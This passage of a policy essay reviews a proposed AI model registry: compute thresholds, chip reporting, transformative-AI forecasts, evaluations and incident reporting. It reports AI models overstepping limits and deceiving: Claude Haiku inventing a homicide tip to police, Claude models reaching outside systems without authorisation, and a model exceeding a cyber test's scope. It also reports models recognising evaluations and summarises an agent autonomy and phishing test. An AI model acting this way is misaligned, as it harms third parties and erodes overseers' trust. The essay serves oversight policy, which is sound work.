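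The EU's lower threshold looks better now than it did in 2024. By the calculation above, it is about where the registry's compute threshold would be if officials had lowered it as methods improved. The EU threshold is also easier to correct, because the Commission can change the figure without a new Act and can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as test results or number of users. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

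The revenue conditions in California and New York protect small companies from paperwork. They also exempt from at least the heaviest duties a well-funded laboratory that has trained a very powerful model but sold little. The registry would have no such exemption, which is an advantage of regulating models by their properties rather than by their owners' sales.

### Chips and data centres

Training a frontier model can take tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so governments can also use hardware to check what developers are doing. McKernon and colleagues want only a little hardware information in the registry. Developers would have to report the total computing capacity of the clusters they use to train and run a model. They would also have to say whether they deploy it on their own machines or through a cloud service, and name the provider. The paper recommends less strongly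 that they report the number and make of their chips and any major expansion.

The proposal leaves out data centre locations and detailed equipment lists. This information could help saboteurs, spies or hackers, and McKernon and colleagues doubt that governments can always protect it. As one example, they cite a nun and two pacifists who got into a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. They also expect companies to resist sharing the information, and see little immediate benefit to officials in having it. The security argument is weaker for locations than for equipment lists, since a large data centre is hard to hide from its neighbours or from satellites. A list showing which building holds which model's weights would be more dangerous.

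Capacity figures could help officials check a developer's claims about training compute. Cheng and McKernon note that Biden's order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But to make this comparison, officials would need to know how long the training lasted, which the recommended entry doesn't include.

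The registry proposal involves reporting hardware and doesn't depend on export controls, which restrict who can buy it. Cheng and McKernon describe the American export controls of October 2022, which barred sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, as part of an "AI arms race". They explain that the US could impose these controls because its companies held 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, but they don't recommend them.

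The controls have since changed direction more than once. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but in May the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. By June it was also applying export controls to finished models, starting with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

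A chip registry would go further than the hardware section of a model registry because it would record who holds the chips, whether or not they have trained a qualifying model. It could therefore help reveal a large unreported training run, which a model registry that relies on developers to come forward cannot do. McKernon and colleagues mention chip registration as one of several current proposals, and Cheng examined it in a separate paper, but the model registry doesn't include it. The nearest idea in Congress has been to track exports. The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to carry a means of verifying their location. That would help against smuggling but give officials little information about chips inside the United States.

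### From compute to a date

How soon a government needs these measures depends on how soon AI becomes powerful enough to matter, and McKernon co-wrote three texts relevant to that question. They are part of Convergence Analysis' work on scenario planning, which means preparing for several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Corin Katzke argued for this approach in the organization's *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, saying that neither experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably.

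McKernon and Justin Bullock chose transformative AI as the milestone for these scenarios in Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, from March 2024. They define it as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society. They suggest this could happen once AI automates a large fraction of current tasks, even if it doesn't match people at everything. They also separate the date when someone builds such a system from the date when it changes society. The gap could be short, since ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. The effects of an agent with its own goals may not depend on people choosing to adopt it.

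In Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (May 2024), McKernon and Zershaaneh Qureshi examined Epoch's Direct Approach, one way of predicting the date. The method assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's work from a human expert's, the AI is as good at that work as the expert. Epoch chose writing scientific papers as the task because it thought software was most likely to transform society by automating science. Epoch then has to estimate how much text a judge must read to be 90% sure that a machine wrote it.

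A scaling law links that amount of text to compute. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because human writing is never fully predictable. An ideal judge can distinguish the machine's text from human writing because of the difference between L and E, and needs roughly twice as much text if that difference halves.

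Real judges are slower than ideal ones, so Epoch multiplies the result by a slowdown factor. If an ideal judge could identify a chess program after 25 moves and people are ten times slower, people would need 250 moves, more than most games last. Similarly, an AI passes the scientific test if people can't identify it within a paper of average length. Epoch estimates the compute needed to train such a model and treats this as an upper limit, because AI might transform science without imitating scientists. It then projects spending on training, the price of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate when developers could afford that compute.

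With Epoch's settings, the method gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. McKernon and Qureshi changed the least certain settings and got very different dates.

| Setting | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Epoch's original: people 6.6 to 433 times slower than an ideal judge | 2033 |
| People 5 to 100 times slower | 2039 |
| The AI must pass for about ten papers instead of one | 2057 |
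| People 2 to 5 times slower | 2076 |

Nobody had measured the slowdown factor, and Convergence Analysis considered none of these settings wildly implausible. Epoch had also found that DeepMind's formula did not fit DeepMind's own data well. When McKernon and Qureshi put Epoch's corrected constants into a different version of the model, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. They were worried that the correction brought the date closer, but warned that these figures did not update the 2033 forecast.

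*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put estimates from a forecasting tournament into the model and found that growth in spending made the most difference, followed closely by progress in algorithms. Overall, the forecasters expected transformative AI to come later than the model predicted from their estimates.

The Direct Approach is far too imprecise to set a legal threshold, even though it appears to offer what regulators lack, a way to translate a capability into an amount of compute. Correcting the formula alone cut the median estimate of the compute required from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Even the lower figure is 100 million times the registry's 10²⁶ FLOP, and because it is an upper limit, it is of little use for estimating when a model could first help someone build a weapon or break into a network.

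### What the scenario work asks of governments

The third text, Convergence Analysis' *Conference Report*, comes from Threshold 2030, a meeting of 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters in Boston in October 2024. McKernon wrote it with Cheng, Bullock and Deger Turan. The participants considered three scenarios for 2030: better versions of existing chatbots, systems that outperform people at 95% of well-defined tasks, and systems that outperform them at all mental work. In the third scenario, they imagined unemployment as high as 40% and governments paying everyone a basic income.

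Their actual forecasts for 2030, which they based on what they thought would happen rather than on the scenarios, were much milder. They expected 9% fewer programmers, 6% more physicians, a modest rise in global unemployment and a stable share of income going to workers. The forecasts were milder partly because they believed businesses would be slow to adopt AI, however capable it became.

Later forecasts were similarly cautious. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports an October 2025 to February 2026 survey of economists, AI specialists, accurate forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%, compared with 2% in typical official and private forecasts. The experts expected about 4% if AI progress were rapid. The survey concerns economic growth, so it offers little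 reassurance about weapons or loss of control.

None of McKernon's three texts recommends a specific policy. McKernon and Bullock say that timelines should determine research priorities, and that if transformative AI were two years away the world might need "immediate and drastic global action", but they don't specify the action. McKernon and Qureshi want better estimates of the Direct Approach's uncertain settings. The conference report calls for new economic measures and more agreement about the role of government, and criticizes the "glaring lack of research on concrete AI economic policies".

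*AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis' agenda for the scenario research, ranks futures in which transformative AI arrives within a decade among the most treacherous, because society would have little time to prepare. The proposed registry is a sensible precaution when timing is uncertain, since it is cheap and its information would be useful whether progress turned out fast or slow. But the proposal leaves oversight of models in development to the long term, which makes sense only if transformative AI is far enough away to allow the wait. McKernon and colleagues don't name any events that should bring the stricter rules forward, such as a developer using its own unreleased model for most of its research, as a plan built on scenarios would.

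## Requiring evaluations and incident reports

Compute thresholds are a substitute for testing what a model can do. In 2024, Cheng and McKernon wanted governments to require such tests eventually but thought it was too early to do so. Besides tests of capability and safety, Convergence Analysis describes alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model's goals match those of its users and of humanity.

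The case for waiting to require evaluations was that legislators can't make developers pass a test that doesn't exist yet. Safety checks in other industries suit products with a settled purpose, but one person may use a model to write an essay and another to seek instructions for a biological weapon. The laws of the time therefore required developers to assess risks without specifying a method or an acceptable result. Cheng and McKernon doubted that regulators could specify these, because their agencies lacked staff, money and expertise. AI companies did nearly all the useful research on safety tests, but they had a conflict of interest and strong reasons to invest in more capable models instead. Cheng and McKernon named METR and Apollo as the most prominent of very few independent testers, and wanted more independent testing within five years.

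Their main example of a modern evaluation was an early study by METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined whether AI agents could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and adapt when a plan failed. They built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude. A program gave each model a goal and a list of possible actions, carried out the action it chose, showed it the result and repeated the cycle.

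Each agent attempted 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to steal a student's university login with a fake email and website. The student had consented, and a person intercepted the emails and played the student's part. When a model refused a task, the overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan, because they were studying ability, not willingness.

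The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One based its phishing email on research about a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks easier than surviving and spreading without human help, so they concluded that the agents were far from being able to do this. But they warned that further training or better supporting software could make the same models much more dangerous, and that their results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

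### A requirement in stages

McKernon and colleagues proposed starting with the tests that developers already choose to run. A developer would report the methods and results in its registry entry, where possible down to individual test questions, along with any successful attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Governments would fund better evaluations, and as these improved, they would gradually become a condition of releasing a model.

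Starting with disclosure is quick, but it lets companies decide how much there is to disclose. A company can report little by testing little, and testing thoroughly may produce evidence for restricting its own model. The final stage is also vague, because McKernon and colleagues don't say whether developers would have to pass the required evaluations or only carry them out. Requiring developers to pass would amount to licensing, which McKernon and colleagues otherwise want to avoid.

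McKernon and colleagues were cautious partly because weak tests can mislead. Governments could begin with narrow tests for known threats, but the public might then take a good result as proof that the model is safe in general, which they call "safety-washing". The danger comes mainly from tests that find no dangerous ability. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too small a budget.

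### Whether the tests are ready

Testing is most advanced in cybersecurity. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest test yet from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than its predecessors and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do to a well-guarded company.

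This work answers one of the doubts from 2024. A government institute, with help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, built a demanding test and used it on a model before release. But the test took five months to build, and two models beat it the first time the institute used it. Its chief executive had expected the test to last much longer. A law that specified this test would already need amending to specify a new one.

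Negative results remain unreliable even in this field. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment from September, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. By December, the same model had solved the institute's hardened network in every completed run. The targets differed, so the findings don't contradict each other, but anyone relying on the September result would have underestimated the model.

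Alignment evaluations are further behind, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason will weaken if the models keep improving. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

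Outside testers have much better access than in 2024. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and request delays in publication. The independent testing that Cheng and McKernon wanted within five years has begun in half that time, but it depends on voluntary agreements. A law could make the access permanent and extend it to developers who haven't volunteered.

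The tests are now good enough for governments to require developers to run them under independent supervision, and to treat a dangerous result as grounds for delaying a release, but not for a pass to entitle a developer to release a model. The EU already requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, wording that avoids tying the law to a test that becomes obsolete. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even before the company uses it internally, which is earlier than the registry would have required anything.

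### Learning from near misses

Cheng and McKernon warned that without good evaluations, governments would probably learn about catastrophic risks from a near miss or a catastrophe. They therefore wanted a way to learn from incidents before a catastrophe happened. Convergence Analysis' *AI incident reporting* uses the American Aviation Safety Reporting System as its main example. Anyone can send NASA a confidential report of a near miss or a breach of safety standards. Aviation workers who report usually receive limited immunity from penalties, and NASA uses the reports to publish warnings and recommendations. The system supplements mandatory reporting, which still applies to accidents.

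The review credits this system with drastically reducing the fatality rate in American aviation. That probably overstates its effect, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. But the case for confidentiality doesn't depend on that claim, because the people who know about a near miss are often those who made the mistake, and they may keep quiet if they expect punishment.

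Cheng and McKernon found no neutral body for AI that collected confidential reports, ran its own safety evaluations and published lessons for the whole field. They also found no system for reporting near misses, and no serious proposal for sharing reports between countries the way nuclear regulators do through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The best-known collection of incidents, the AI Incident Database, relied on news articles and other public sources, and developers did not have to contribute or respond to it.

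Researchers have since worked on designing a better system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries about near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had argued in 2024 for combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public. International progress has been slower. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, and proposed a common framework.

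### The duty to report severe incidents

In spring 2024, Cheng and McKernon predicted that the US, the EU and China would all require reports of severe AI incidents within two to three years. They expected some of these requirements to come from broader laws, such as cybersecurity laws.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice sets 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other harms |
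| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same events as in California | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
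| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Cybersecurity incidents above set levels of disruption or loss, whether or not AI is involved | One hour for operators of critical infrastructure, generally four for other companies |

The prediction was right about the EU and China. China's rules, which took effect in November 2025, are the kind of broader law Cheng and McKernon expected. The 2023 draft they reviewed covered incidents that disrupted water, power or transport for more than 100,000 people, or caused direct losses above 5 million yuan. In the US, the prediction has come true only in individual states, because Congress has not created a general federal duty.

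None of these laws has a general requirement to report near misses. California's clause on deceptive models comes closest, because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. But it covers only deception, and it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to devise and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave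 no description of the killer.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip to 28 September, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic published the case two days after telling them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact".

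None of the four laws in the table appears to have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the tip had no apparent connection to a catastrophic risk. California's clause covers models that deceive their developers, so a model lying to the police doesn't count. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line of models, may also fall below the state's compute threshold. New York's reporting requirement had not taken effect, and China's rules don't obviously apply to an American company's test on an American website.

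The tip was a minor near miss. If the police had taken it seriously, they might have wasted time or suspected an innocent person. A duty to report near misses within three days of discovery would have required a report by 1 October, almost a week before the police heard from Anthropic. It would not have shortened the 72 days before anyone at the company noticed.

Only better monitoring could have shortened that period. McKernon and colleagues recommend that developers tell the registry which safety indicators they track after release, what level triggers a response, and when they would alert the authorities. Governments would at first rely on companies to monitor the models, even though companies could then withhold or doctor information. A plan for monitoring customers' use could also easily miss incidents like the Philadelphia case, in which Haiku was already on sale but sent the tip during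 one of Anthropic's own tests. The requirement should cover any run, internal or not, in which a model can reach real systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

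Government testers have also had incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

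A shared near-miss system would be most useful for problems like this, which recur at different organisations. After the first report, a neutral body could have warned every developer and tester to check their internet connections and search their old logs. Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on 30 July, but it didn't announce a suspension of live internet access for all its internal evaluations until October.

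### Cost, liability and over-reporting

Looking for incidents can be expensive. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which software narrowed to 9.2 million for Claude to review. A small company might struggle to do the same, but it would have far fewer transcripts, and a duty limited to frontier developers would mostly affect companies with the money and tools to comply. Incompatible rules also add expense, which is easier to avoid. A company operating in several places already faces reporting deadlines ranging from one hour to 15 days, and governments could at least agree on a common reporting form.

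Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Complete immunity would be too generous, because a negligent company could escape the consequences by confessing first. Aviation gives limited immunity to the worker who reports. A similar scheme for AI could protect employees and keep near-miss reports confidential, while leaving victims free to sue using evidence from other sources. California already exempts its incident reports from public-records requests. The people affected should still be told about an incident. The Philadelphia police, for example, needed to know about the tip even if the report was confidential.

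Over-reporting is the hardest problem. Chatbots make so many mistakes that a loose definition of an incident would bury the serious cases, but a strict one would exclude the Philadelphia tip. The best answer is to use a strict definition for mandatory reports and a looser one for voluntary reports, as aviation does. Developers could also group similar events, as Anthropic did when it sorted its October cases into four categories. They could then send a count with a few detailed examples. NASA handles roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, so a large volume is manageable if a government will pay for the analysts.
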